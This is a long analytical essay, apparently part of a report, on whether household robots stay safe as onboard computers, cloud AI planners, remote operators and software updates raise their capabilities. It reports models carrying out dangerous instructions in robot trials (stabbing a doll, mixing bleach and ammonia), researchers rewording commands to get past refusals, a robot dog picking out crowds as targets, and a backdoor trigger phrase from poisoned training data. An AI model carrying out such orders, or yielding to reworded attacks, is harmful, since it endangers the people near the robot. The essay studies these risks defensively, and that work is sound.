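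Interpreting a scene slows a robot's reaction to it. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) measured this with a small model for drones running on an AGX Orin. A single movement command took 51 milliseconds, or 154 to 165 when the model also wrote two or three sentences about the scene. The system therefore gives movement priority and describes the scene less often. In a kitchen, a robot designed this way would move its arm quickly but rely on older information about who is standing beside it.

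A separate safety monitor, such as the second model that checked each step in Zhu and colleagues' tests, also needs computing power. Two 7-billion-parameter models at 4 bits would fill 7 of the Orin Nano's 8 GB, leaving too little memory for anything else. A Thor could hold both, but they would share its memory bandwidth, so each could generate at most 39 tokens a second when both were running. A specialised monitor could be smaller. The 4-billion-parameter hazard detector described in *HomeGuard* would need about 2 GB.

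The monitor also has to keep working when the planner is busy or has crashed. Maheshwari explains that Thor can divide its graphics processor into isolated parts and reserve one for critical work. That protects the monitor from an overloaded planner, but not from a failure of the whole chip. NVIDIA sells a related computer for industrial machines, the IGX Thor, which has a "functional safety island", a section of the chip set aside for safety. One version adds a separate safety microcontroller on the circuit board. The Jetson Thor data sheet lists neither. A robot maker can add its own safety processor, though 1X's published specifications for NEO do not mention one.

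A robot's computer also needs steady power. When motors suddenly draw a large current, the voltage can dip enough to restart a computer that shares their supply. Shaw and colleagues gave their $1,300 robot separate power lines to prevent this. A restart would be especially dangerous in a two-legged robot, because its motors draw the most current when it is trying to recover from a stumble and needs the computer to stay upright.

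A maker can avoid many of these limits by moving heavy computation to a computer elsewhere, but the robot then depends on a network that can fail. Chiam and colleagues list what the robot would still need on board: a simple controller that takes over when the connection drops, a timer that detects missing signals, and an age limit beyond which the robot ignores remote commands.

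## Intelligence from outside: cloud models, remote operators and intruders

A household robot with Wi-Fi can take orders from a general AI model in a data centre, a remote operator the owner has authorised, or an intruder who has hacked into it. The robot can lose its connection, but while it is connected, its own processor no longer limits how well it can plan. The third premise of the bounded-risk argument covers only planning done on the robot itself.

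### The robot as a tool

AI models already use calculators, search engines and whole computers as tools. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that they can use a robot in the same way. The robot sends its camera images and sensor readings to the model, and the model sends back motor commands. The robot needs no new processor, sensors or motors. At most, it needs a software update that gives the model access to its sensors and motors. Later improvements can happen entirely in the data centre.

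Most robots today run on an onboard model that engineers have fitted to that type of robot. Isola, a professor at MIT, points out that this makes progress slow but deliberate, since somebody has to decide to give each type of robot AI and then do the work. Engineers don't have to fit a general model to a particular body, so the same model might control a car as easily as a factory arm. Robots driven by general models still perform far worse than purpose-built systems, he writes, but he expects more machines to gain some intelligence, and sooner.

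Isola concedes that the models are slow, partly because they take time to work out each command and partly because of the internet connection. They may also be less reliable than established robot software, he concedes, which matters most where a mistake could hurt somebody. He suspects that engineers will overcome both limits but gives no timetable. His short essay contains no original experiments, so the strength of its argument depends on other people's tests.

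### What Anthropic tested

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, ran one of the broadest of these tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published it in July. The researchers gave 12 general AI models from five companies control of several bodies. The simplest were toys: a pendulum to balance, a one-legged hopper and a pair of pinball flippers. The others were simulations of real robots:

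- the Unitree Go2, a robot dog with 12 motorised joints
- the Unitree G1 humanoid, with 29
- a Franka robot arm with 7 joints, fixed in place in a mock kitchen.

They also let some models steer a real Go2. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes Anthropic employees programming the same kind of robot with Claude's help.

The models could control these bodies in four ways. Under direct control, a model repeatedly set the force in each joint or the next small movement of the gripper. Under code control, it wrote a program that turned sensor readings into motor commands. In the third, it designed the training for a small neural network, which then drove the robot. In the fourth, it sent simple commands to a movement policy that someone else had trained.

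For the toys and the legged robots, Berman and colleagues paused the simulation whenever a model was working out its next command, so a falling robot stayed frozen until the command arrived. Those results show what the models could do if they were fast enough, which is more than they could do with a real robot. The simulation kept running for the arm because it was bolted to a table and couldn't fall over while waiting.

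Combined scores ranged from 0.115, for Claude Opus 4, to 0.389, for Claude Mythos Preview. The score is a normalised average across tasks and bodies, including both pendulums and humanoids. It leaves out the navigation tests, so it is better for comparing models than for judging what any of them could do in a house.

When the models controlled the arm directly, they succeeded in between 0 and 5.5% of attempts at chores such as putting a plate on the stove. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. The newer models often reached and touched the right object before they failed. No model got the humanoid up from the floor in any trial, even with the clock stopped. The newer Claude models were somewhat better than the older ones at keeping it standing.

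The robot dog was easier. Several models wrote programs that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, long enough for Berman and colleagues to count it as stable. Writing programs matters for the third premise because a finished program can run on a modest processor without the model. Some of a cloud model's skill could therefore remain on the robot after the connection is cut.

### The gap in speed, and a way round it

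To control a legged robot's joints directly in real time, a model would have to send a command about every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, current models take 2.5 to 5 seconds per command, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow. Adding camera images usually raised the wait to between 5 and 15 seconds, and a high reasoning setting raised it to between 15 and 60 seconds.

Faster models alone would not be enough, because signals take time to travel. Light in an optical fibre covers about 2,400 km in 12 milliseconds. A data centre more than 1,200 km away could not reply in time even if its model answered instantly, and real connections add further delays.

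A movement policy on the robot avoids much of this problem. For the navigation tests, Berman and colleagues gave the robot dog a trained walking policy that accepts orders such as "forward at half a metre per second, turning slightly left" and works out the rapid joint corrections itself. Each order stays useful for several seconds, so a model that answers every few seconds can still steer. Two-legged home robots already carry such a policy because they can't walk without one, so an outside model would not have to supply it. The onboard computer of a connected robot therefore has to handle reflexes, but the planning can be done elsewhere.

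The delay still matters when something changes quickly. At NEO's walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a robot would travel 3.5 to 7 metres between commands, the length of many kitchens. Tests with the real robot dog showed some of the consequences. Grok 4.1 Fast, which was supposed to find a table, mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot charging at the door until the researchers stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 treated a small rubbish bin as out of the way, and the robot walked into it, caught a leg and dragged the bin a couple of metres. No model managed to steer the robot through a full lap of the office corridors.

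Most of these failures happened because the models lost track of where the robot was. Across 11 simulated navigation tasks, Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 out of 100. Adding a readout of the robot's heading in degrees raised the score of every model the researchers tried it with.

### How much depends on what comes with the robot

The models also did far better when supervising a trained arm policy than when controlling the arm directly. Berman and colleagues paired each model with MolmoAct, a VLA, which proposed each movement for the general model to accept, change or replace. On familiar chores, however, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the general models overruled good proposals. The researchers then added three chores that MolmoAct could not do at all. Mythos Preview completed a significant share of them, and a few other models completed some.

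The sample is small, with three chores and 36 attempts per model. But the result bears directly on the bounded-risk argument, which depends on a modest robot being unable to cope when something unfamiliar gets in its way. An outside model seems to help most in that situation.

Better information can help even more. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the exact position of every object and ready-made software for moving the gripper to a chosen point, and let it keep trying. It wrote programs that completed most of the simulated chores in LIBERO, the collection Anthropic also took its arm tests from. The table compares the results, with the figure for MolmoAct taken from Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

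| Controller | What it had to work with | LIBERO chores completed |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Camera images, force readings and small gripper movements | 0 to 5.5% |
| Mythos Preview | The same, plus a cursor that identifies an object and its distance | 32% of a 10-chore subset, against 6% without the cursor |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact object positions, motion software, repeated attempts | 84.9% |
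| MolmoAct | Camera images, after training on robot movements | 86% |

The groups used different selections of chores, so small differences between their results mean little. Tsui and colleagues also let the model retry after failing, and it averaged between 2 and 26 attempts per task, depending on the difficulty. A robot in a real kitchen couldn't reset a dropped plate as a simulator does. It also wouldn't be given a list of exact positions, although it could estimate some of them with good depth cameras.

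The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports a similar pattern in a study of 12 leading models by Nvidia and several universities. The models did well when they could call a ready-made command for grasping and lifting an object, but their success fell sharply when they had to assemble the same action from image processing and arm geometry. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough for a robot's own computer, to use such commands. It stacked cubes in 76% of attempts on a real arm. For simple jobs, good ready-made commands can make up for a small model, so an inspector would need to know which commands a robot's software offers as well as which model uses them.

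### The results since July

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and it was much better than earlier general models at controlling robot arms directly. Most independent measurements come from *Robocurve*, the Y Combinator launch page of a small public benefit corporation that tests robots and the models that control them. Jay Chooi, a co-founder of the company, told Understanding Robots that success at placing a block in a bowl rose from 5% with Claude Fable 5 to 95% with Astra. That is one easy task, but other developers' videos show Astra slicing cucumbers and painting a bridge with a cheap arm.

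Astra still paused for several seconds before each movement, according to Understanding Robots. The article says the model is far too large to run on a robot, and quotes Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student, who doubts that Astra will simply take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. In an earlier Robocurve test, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, while a specialised robot model took seven seconds.

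Part of that slowness comes from the software between the model and the arm. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then kept the same model and arm but let Astra adjust the arm's speed and send several commands at once, without waiting for a new answer each time. Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of four minutes.

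The same article reports a test of nine general models on a simulated G1, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published on November 25. No model could get this humanoid off the floor in July, but in this test a separate controller kept it balanced while the models wrote code to direct it. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and industrial tasks. All nine models earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry in the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed a total of five dishes in the rack.

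The models could get the robot to a place but could seldom pick anything up there. When they moved a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms. This weakness limits, for now, harm involving tools such as knives and bottles. It does much less to limit harm that needs only the robot's body, because a robot that can walk to a chosen spot can fall when it gets there. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after the researchers had told them it was fragile.

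Google trains models specifically for robots and divides them between the data centre and the robot. According to SiliconANGLE, a planning model in Google's Gemini Robotics 2 series, called ER 2, sends instructions to a movement model, one version of which runs on the humanoid's own computer. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. A remote model can therefore make a robot safer as well as more capable, if the command to stop arrives in time.

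*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the next version on November 10. It depends more heavily on the network. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, it runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands. Google reports that humanoids using it assembled car parts in Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. Factory assembly is repetitive, and Google has so far supplied the model only to partner companies, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model would work in homes. It does show that a humanoid can do precise work with much of its intelligence on remote servers.

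Two days later Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents as a fast model for everyday tasks. *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model* (Kumari, 2026) lists coding, research and data analysis as its uses, and reports Google's claim that it finishes tasks 2.5 times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Flash. If somebody connected it to a robot, the extra speed would help with steering but would close very little of a 200-fold gap in balancing.

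### A person with a headset

A robot with a modest computer can act with human intelligence if a person steers it remotely. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X's NEO robot needs a remote operator for most tasks that take longer than about 30 seconds. Owners schedule these sessions in an app. The operator works at the company's headquarters in California and can see and hear through the robot. The robot's ears light up blue during the session. The owner can end the session at any time, and nobody is supposed to connect without a request.

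Owners can also opt out of some collection and sharing of the video. 1X has a reason to want the video, since its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes remote control as a temporary stage in which the company collects data from customers' homes to train NEO to work alone. According to BGR, Unitree also tells customers to expect teleoperation for most tasks.

Only the owner gives this consent, not the visitors, carers or children in the same room, who may not know what blue ears mean. The lights mainly protect people against operators who follow the rules. If software switches them on, an intruder who controls that software might be able to leave them off. Because 1X lets owners steer NEO from their own headsets, somebody who stole an owner's login might be able to steer it too.

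Teleoperation requires little onboard computing. The robot only has to keep its balance, send video and copy the operator's hand movements, while the operator does the understanding and planning. A person reacts to a sudden event in about a quarter of a second, at least ten times as fast as the models in Anthropic's tests. For a robot sold with this feature, the third premise is false from the day of delivery. The family's protection depends on 1X's choice of employees, the owner's control over sessions and the security of the connection.

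### When the order itself is harmful

An outside model may refuse an order that a simple robot would carry out. Robocurve tested this in September in a trial called RoboHarm, which connected three AI systems to real robot arms and gave each system five dangerous instructions, repeating each one 20 times. The instructions included mixing liquids labelled as bleach and ammonia, putting a power bank in water and stabbing a doll. Leong (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* that GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of its 100 tasks and completed the action 62% of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab the doll and none of the other 80.

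Leong counts no safety refusals by Astra in the trial, while Origo's *Nyugtalanító kísérlet* (2026), a Hungarian news report, counts two. The third system, the specialised robot model MolmoAct2, never refused, but it often lacked the skill to do what it was told, as did GPT-6 Luna in Zhu and colleagues' RoboRisk tests.

Origo also notes that only the instruction about the doll contained a violent word. This suggests that Fable was responding more to the wording than to what the cameras showed, though five scenes with one wording each are too few to be sure. Astra did much better in RoboRisk, where it usually refused plainly unsafe orders. The two groups used different instructions and different software around the model, and Robocurve worded its requests so that the danger depended partly on the scene. Evidently, how a model refuses in one set-up does not reliably show how it will refuse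 in another.

People can also get around refusals on purpose. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) describes tests in which Barez and colleagues gave text instructions to several robots driven by language models. The robots rejected openly malicious commands but accepted harmful ones after the researchers reworded them. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds of people as targets. The researchers did not need to break into any hardware, so a secure connection would not have stopped them.

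Google reports progress on this problem. On its own set of 1,500 prompts designed to get a robot to do something dangerous, a system using Gemini 4 Argon responded safely 98.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the older ER 2, according to UA.News. If the 98.8% applies to the whole set, about 18 prompts still drew unsafe responses. Someone trying to cause harm can keep looking for a prompt that works, so the result is more reassuring about ordinary users than about determined ones.

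Barez concludes that a robot's safety should not depend on its AI being right. He recommends zones around people that the arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. The zones would work no matter who controlled the robot, as long as an outside controller could not switch them off. The brake suits an arm or a wheeled robot better than a two-legged one, which may fall on somebody when it stops.

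### Intruders, and what a fleet has in common

The software that lets an invited model reach a robot's sensors and motors could also let intruders reach them. Isola expects users to control access through permissions, but warns in a footnote that the connection could be open to hacking.

In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported an undocumented remote-access service on Unitree's Go1, an older robot dog. Anyone with the service's key could reach the cameras and controls of the robots connected to it. Unitree changed the key and shut the service down. In September 2025 the same researchers disclosed a flaw in several newer Unitree models, including the G1 humanoid. An intruder within radio range could take full control of a robot's main computer, and a compromised robot could then compromise others nearby. Later that month Unitree said it had completed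 most of the fixes and would send them to owners.

In both cases a single weakness affected every robot that shared the software. Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in homes, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a fault that lets an intruder in. If the faults are unrelated, the maker should expect about one break-in a year and can learn from it before the next. Now suppose all the robots share one program, which has the same yearly chance of a serious flaw. The average is still one break-in a year, even though the break-ins now come 10,000 at a time, about once in 10,000 years.

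The chance would probably not stay at 1 in 10,000 either. A flaw that gives access to 10,000 homes is worth far more to an attacker than one that gives access to a single home, so more people will look for it. An advantage of shared software is that the maker can repair every robot with the same update, but only if the robots are still connected and the intruder hasn't blocked the update.

An intruder who wants each robot to respond to what is happening in its own room needs a controller for each one. Copies of a general AI model could do this, but for now they are expensive to run. In the bottle experiment with the improved controls, Astra's processing cost averaged $12.72 per attempt, or roughly $190 an hour. Running 10,000 robots at that rate would cost about $1.9 million an hour, unless the attacker had also stolen the computing power. This expense is an obstacle, but it may not last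 for the ten years that somebody might keep a robot. Robocurve cut the cost per attempt by 92%, from $164.34 with the original controls, without changing the model.

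## Whether a robot's capability could rise suddenly

The fourth premise of the bounded-risk argument is that the limit on a robot's planning does not rise quickly or unnoticed. A family might keep a robot for ten years, so the premise has to hold long after anyone tested the robot in a laboratory. A rise in capability could be sudden in three ways:

- **Faster than the past trend.** A new model does much better than earlier results would have led engineers to expect.
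- **Faster than re-testing.** The software changes again before anyone has finished testing the previous version. Even steady progress can be sudden in this way if testing is slow.
- **At once across all robots sold.** Every robot of one model gains an ability on the same day, however long researchers took to develop it.

A robot's capability could rise suddenly in homes without a sudden advance in research. If a company spent five years slowly teaching robots to open child-resistant caps and then released the skill to 10,000 homes overnight, the release might surprise parents but would not surprise the researchers. A breakthrough that makers installed only in new robots would surprise the researchers but would not change the robots already in homes.

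### One update, every home

Without any research breakthrough, a maker could improve the capability of all the robots it has sold by sending them new software over a network, which is called an over-the-air update. On a 100-megabit-per-second connection, a robot could download a compressed 7-billion-parameter planner in under five minutes.

A robot whose planner runs in a data centre could become more capable without downloading anything. Google designed its planning model ER 2 to leave movement to whichever VLA a developer has chosen. A developer whose robots relied on the previous version, ER 1.6, could therefore switch them all to ER 2 without replacing the software that moves their arms. Google reports that with ER 2, robots can track their own progress, adapt if something goes wrong and work together in a shared space. The second premise depends on a modest robot being unable to adapt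 in this way, but a change on somebody else's server could give it that ability.

Such changes are frequent. Google DeepMind (2025) released ER 1.5 in September 2025, and Google released ER 1.6 and ER 2 over the next ten months. Models that run on the robot are also becoming easier to swap. Google DeepMind (2026) says its latest onboard model can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data, though only early-access partners can use it so far.

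Whether this is faster than re-testing depends on what the tests are for. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes a careful comparison by the Toyota Research Institute that took 1,800 runs on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. At ten minutes a run, one robot running nonstop could finish the real runs in less than two weeks, so a maker could measure average skill between Google's releases. Testing for rare, serious accidents takes many more runs.

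### Project Fetch

In August 2025 Anthropic asked two teams of its employees, none of them robotics experts, to make a robot dog retrieve a beach ball. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, while the other had only the internet. Ilie and colleagues had first checked whether Opus 4.1 could do the job alone, but it got stuck working out how to connect to the robot.

By June 2026 they had repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. The tasks included connecting to the robot's sensors and writing a program to detect the ball.

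| | Four tasks that both human teams finished | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not finish |
| Team with Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

Part of the apparent leap in ten months, from failure to working about 19 times as fast as the better team, comes from removing one obstacle at the start. Opus 4.1 failed there, so nobody knows how well it would have done the later tasks if someone had connected the robot for it.

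Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It positioned the robot behind the ball but could not control the nudges well enough to bring the ball back. The employees' programs had failed too, although people succeeded when they steered the robot by hand. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, and Ilie and colleagues think it very likely that current Claude models could do the same with more time and supporting software. The experiment shows a large gain in programming a robot, but it provides very little evidence about physical skill because none of the tasks tested fast control of individual joints.

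Still, Anthropic had not tried to make its models better at robotics. Ilie and colleagues attribute the gain to general scaling, the overall growth of the models and their training. An inspector who followed only robotics research could have missed it, which weakens the claim that capability will not rise unnoticed. An intruder would also face the first obstacle, connecting to an unfamiliar robot. However, the researcher had given Opus 4.7 permission and a cable, so its success does not show that it could break into a robot.

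### What 9% and 56% mean

Figure's trials of Helix 2.5, published on September 17, 2026, tested physical skill directly. The company had its robots tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels in 30 homes it rented in the San Francisco Bay Area, as described in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a report from 腾讯科技, the technology desk of the Chinese company Tencent. The robots completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿.

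A second version of the model, trained without a dataset called Index, completed 9%, or 8.3% according to Леви's column *«Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении»* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Index consists of videos of people doing everyday things, which Figure collects through a phone app and wearable cameras.

The two percentages are for two different models. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), both had the same design, training settings and examples of the three chores, but one started from random numbers and the other from a network already trained on Index. This is a good way to measure what the dataset contributes, but it does not mean that Figure's robots improved from 9% to 56% over any period. Figure had built its previous model, Helix 02, on an existing vision-language model, so the version that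 started from random numbers was probably weaker than anything the company would have put in a home.

爱范儿 reports a comparison that comes closer to showing change over time. Helix 02, which Figure introduced in January, needed training data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate at a single familiar site while working in 30 unfamiliar homes, and adapting it to the chores took half as much data. If Figure no longer has to collect data in each home before a new skill works there, the skill can spread as fast as a software update.

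The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained them on all three chores elsewhere. To pass, a robot had to finish the whole chore without a human intervening for safety. In the tidying test, it had to put away 13 to 15 toys, with at most a minute for each.

Grading a robot only on whole tasks can make a moderate gain in skill look like a leap. Suppose a robot must clear 14 toys from a room and gets one try at each. If it handles each toy correctly 84% of the time, it clears the whole room in 0.84¹⁴, or about 9%, of attempts. At 96% per toy, it clears the room in 56% of attempts. This is only an illustration, because Figure's scores cover all three chores, but cutting the error rate per toy from 16% to 4% would be enough to produce a jump of that size.

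All these results are Figure's own, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently peer-reviewed them. Figure also claims that success rises predictably as it adds Index data. If so, the gain may have been large but no faster than the trend, and anyone with Figure's curve could have forecast it. Physical Intelligence has described a less gradual pattern, in which the ability to learn robot tasks from videos of people emerges as models grow, so a forecaster who had tested only the smaller models would have missed it.

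### Why gains might be slow

Brooks argued in 2025 that training robots on videos will not make them dexterous. He says that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already had good ways to record those signals and prepare them for a computer. Speech systems, for example, built on decades of telephone research that had established what parts of the sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

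A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she took about four times as long, even though she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. He expects it to be more than ten years before humanoids with even minimal dexterity are first used profitably.

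Data from real robots is also scarce. Figure trained its first Helix on about 500 hours of robot movement. Figure's *Introducing Index* explains that the company then tried to buy more data, but sellers could not supply enough with the variety and quality it needed. According to Леви, Index now grows by about 35 minutes of video every second, or 500 hours roughly every 14 minutes. But the videos show people moving, not robots, and a video of a hand turning a key does not record how hard the fingers pressed, so if Brooks is right, Figure is collecting the wrong kind of data.

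The Helix 2.5 results don't settle this, because the chores depend little on the sense of touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimated that robots trained by demonstration could place things to within 1 to 3 cm, which he noted is enough for folding towels. In Figure's test, a towel passed if its corners were within an inch (about 2.5 cm) of each other.

Another reason to expect slow gains is that a robot must make far fewer errors to succeed reliably than to succeed occasionally. In the example of the 14 toys, a robot that cleared the room in 99% of attempts could make a mistake with only 0.07% of the toys, about one fifty-seventh of the error rate at which it cleared the room in 56% of attempts. Rivière and Denain report uneven results on real laundry. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success, but napkins are nearly identical.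 Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans. As of February 2026, no robot had cleaned a whole kitchen or attempted a complete recipe for pasta or salad.

A software update cannot give a robot new hands. Rachman and colleagues count mechanical hands among the field's lasting limitations because they are far less dexterous than human hands. If poor hands are holding home robots back, robots already sold will improve only a little, and faster progress will require new models, which people buy one at a time.

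### How well those reasons hold up

Holson's own test casts some doubt on the argument about hands. In September 2025 he proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of 15 household tasks, such as using a key, turning a sock the right way out and spreading peanut butter. Brooks cited them as things any eight-year-old can do but robots could not. Holson thought at the time that home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Within three months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Briefly's summary of that article, *Why humanoid robots are learning everyday tasks faster than expected*.

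Holson, an expert in the field, had chosen tasks that he thought would need force feedback or hands with many fingers. In a comment reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admits he was wrong, because the company had managed with cameras and simple pincers. He had blamed robots' hardware for failures that better software could fix. Others may be making the same mistake about robots already in homes, in which case those robots could improve much more than people expect from their hands.

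The result does not refute Brooks, who also says that robots trained on one task do badly outside it. Physical Intelligence trained its model separately for each task, usually on less than nine hours of data, and reports an average success rate of only 52%. Rivière and Denain add that its robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key and that the company did not show it opening locks other than those in the demonstrations.

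Experts have also shortened their forecasts, though by less than it first appears. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, on when robots will be part of daily life. Three years ago he would have said probably not in his lifetime, and two years ago maybe in 10 years. Now he says 5 to 10 years. The first change was a surprise, but the second is consistent with his earlier forecast, which would now leave about eight years. Tan's employer sells robot models and Brooks's company sells a rival to humanoids, so both men have a commercial interest in the subject.

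A software update can raise the limits a maker has set on a robot, even if its body stays the same. An update that let NEO run instead of walk would make its collisions about twenty times as energetic without making it any more dexterous. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, so customers may well ask for faster ones, and a maker could raise a limit simply to meet that demand.

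Harm can also require much less reliability than useful work. Rivière and Denain estimate that a robot costing about $20,000 could attract a large consumer market if it folded laundry and cleaned with more than 90% reliability. Few people would buy one that succeeded 5% of the time. But if an intruder sent a harmful command to robots in 10,000 homes and it worked in 5% of them, it would cause harm in 500 homes. If a single robot could try the same action every night without anyone noticing, it would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 nights.

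These figures hold only if the failures are harmless and unnoticed. A robot that drops a pan while trying to hurt someone would probably wake the household, and the owner would switch it off. Harming someone who runs away or fights back still takes skill and speed, so slow progress in capability protects an alert adult much better than a baby or somebody asleep.

### A jump in skill is not the same as a jump in harm

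Average skill is how well a robot does its ordinary chores. The worst possible harm is the most damage it could do through a fault, an accident or deliberate misuse. An update can raise either while barely changing the other.

| Change to the robot | Average skill | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Better training in folding towels and collecting toys | Rises a lot | Hardly changes |
| A higher speed limit | Hardly changes, though chores take less time | Rises, because the robot can hit people harder |
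| A firmer, more accurate grip | Rises | Rises, because the robot can now use knives and bottles |
| A cloud planner that adapts and directs several robots | Rises | Rises, because robots can keep trying and act together |
| A new connection for outside AI models | Does not change until somebody uses it | Rises to whatever the best connected model could do |

The Helix 2.5 trials are evidence of a large gain in average skill on three fairly gentle chores. They provide little evidence about the worst harm a Figure robot could do, because it could already injure somebody by falling on them before it could make a bed. Updating the speed limit could change that worst harm substantially, but an inspector who scored only completed chores would see almost no difference.

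A rise in average skill often shows first in partial results. Physical Intelligence recorded how much of each Olympic task its robots completed, as well as whether they finished. Its main model completed 72% of a task on average, while one without earlier robot training completed 9% and finished no tasks. A model that also finished none but completed 80% on average would be much closer to a sudden rise in its success rate, but if only finished tasks counted, it would score zero too. Figure's published success rates give no partial credit, so they would not show that such a rise was close.

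Another early sign is how much a model helps people before it can work alone. In Project Fetch, the team with Opus 4.1 finished the shared tasks in half the other team's time, ten months before Anthropic reported that a newer model could do them by itself. For robots already at work, the equivalent is how often remote operators have to step in. A customer of Physical Intelligence reports that success rates rose with each new generation of the company's model, and that its remote staff found the work less tiring with the latest one. Physical Intelligence published this account itself, so it is not independent evidence, but a maker could count the interventions for every version it releases.

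A more capable model usually exists in the maker's laboratory before it reaches every home. The difference in capability between the maker's newest internal model and the one its customers have is roughly how much the robots could improve in one night. Outsiders can estimate this difference only if the maker publishes results for both models.

A robot's average score can hide a rise in the worst harm it could do, so detecting that rise requires other observations. Some are in the update itself, such as a higher limit on speed or force, a new tool the robot may use, or permission for an outside model to control it. Others are in the robot's behaviour. It may start looking for another way round when somebody shuts a door, or two robots may begin dividing a job between them. Neither is harmful in itself, and owners would probably welcome both, but the second premise assumes that a modest robot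 lacks these abilities.

Failed attempts at something dangerous may be the most useful warning. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Luna accepted unsafe orders but fumbled the object. A maker that counted only injuries would record a robot that behaved this way as safe. If the maker also counted dangerous attempts that failed through clumsiness, it would know how much harm the robot could do with a better grip.

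## Showing that a robot is safe when its software can change

If one update can change what every robot of a model can do, a maker cannot test the robot once and rely on the result for ten years. The maker can instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is safe enough for a stated use. For each update, the maker can then work out which parts of the argument the update undermines. How much of the argument still holds depends on what it is based on.

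*Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how to justify the safety of advanced AI, explains the possible grounds with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is in jail, because he is an infant who can't walk yet, or because he doesn't steal. The report calls these grounds control, inability and trustworthiness. For a household robot, they mean:

- **Control.** The body and independent safety functions prevent the harm, whatever the AI commands.
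- **Inability.** The AI is not capable of the harm.
- **Trustworthiness.** The AI is capable of the harm but behaves well.

### What supports each ground, and how long it lasts

Measurements and fault tests support a control argument. An engineer can command an arm to push as hard as it can, measure the force, then crash the main computer and measure again. The argument covers blows, trapped hands and, less securely, falls. A better AI model, a cloud link or an intruder doesn't weaken the argument unless one of them can change or bypass the limits.

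An inability argument needs a red team, testers who try to make the system do harm. *Safety Cases* recommends training the model on the dangerous task, because failing after training is much stronger evidence of inability than failing when only instructed. The testers also have to try extra software around the model. For a robot, that would include ready-made grasping commands and exact object positions, which greatly improved general models' control of robot arms. The argument mainly covers harm that takes several steps, such as following someone from room to room. It also covers accidents that the robot is too clumsy to cause, such as pouring from a bottle it can't open.

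A safety argument based on a robot's inability to cause harm is the easiest kind to invalidate. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability, but that later ones will need other arguments as AI systems cross dangerous thresholds. A home robot could cross one as soon as somebody connects it to a stronger planner.

A trustworthiness argument relies on tests of behaviour in many situations. In principle it covers every hazard, but the evidence is weak, since even the best planner in the RoboRisk tests caused potential harm in 9% of simulated runs. Homes also differ from test kitchens, and an input too rare to appear in the tests may still occur in one of 10,000 homes. Sinha and colleagues say that a robot's model could also acquire a hidden trigger from contaminated training data. A harmless-looking phrase such as "for testing only" might then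 switch off its cautious behaviour, and testers who never used the phrase wouldn't find out.

| Ground | Does it survive a better model? | A cloud link? | An intruder? |
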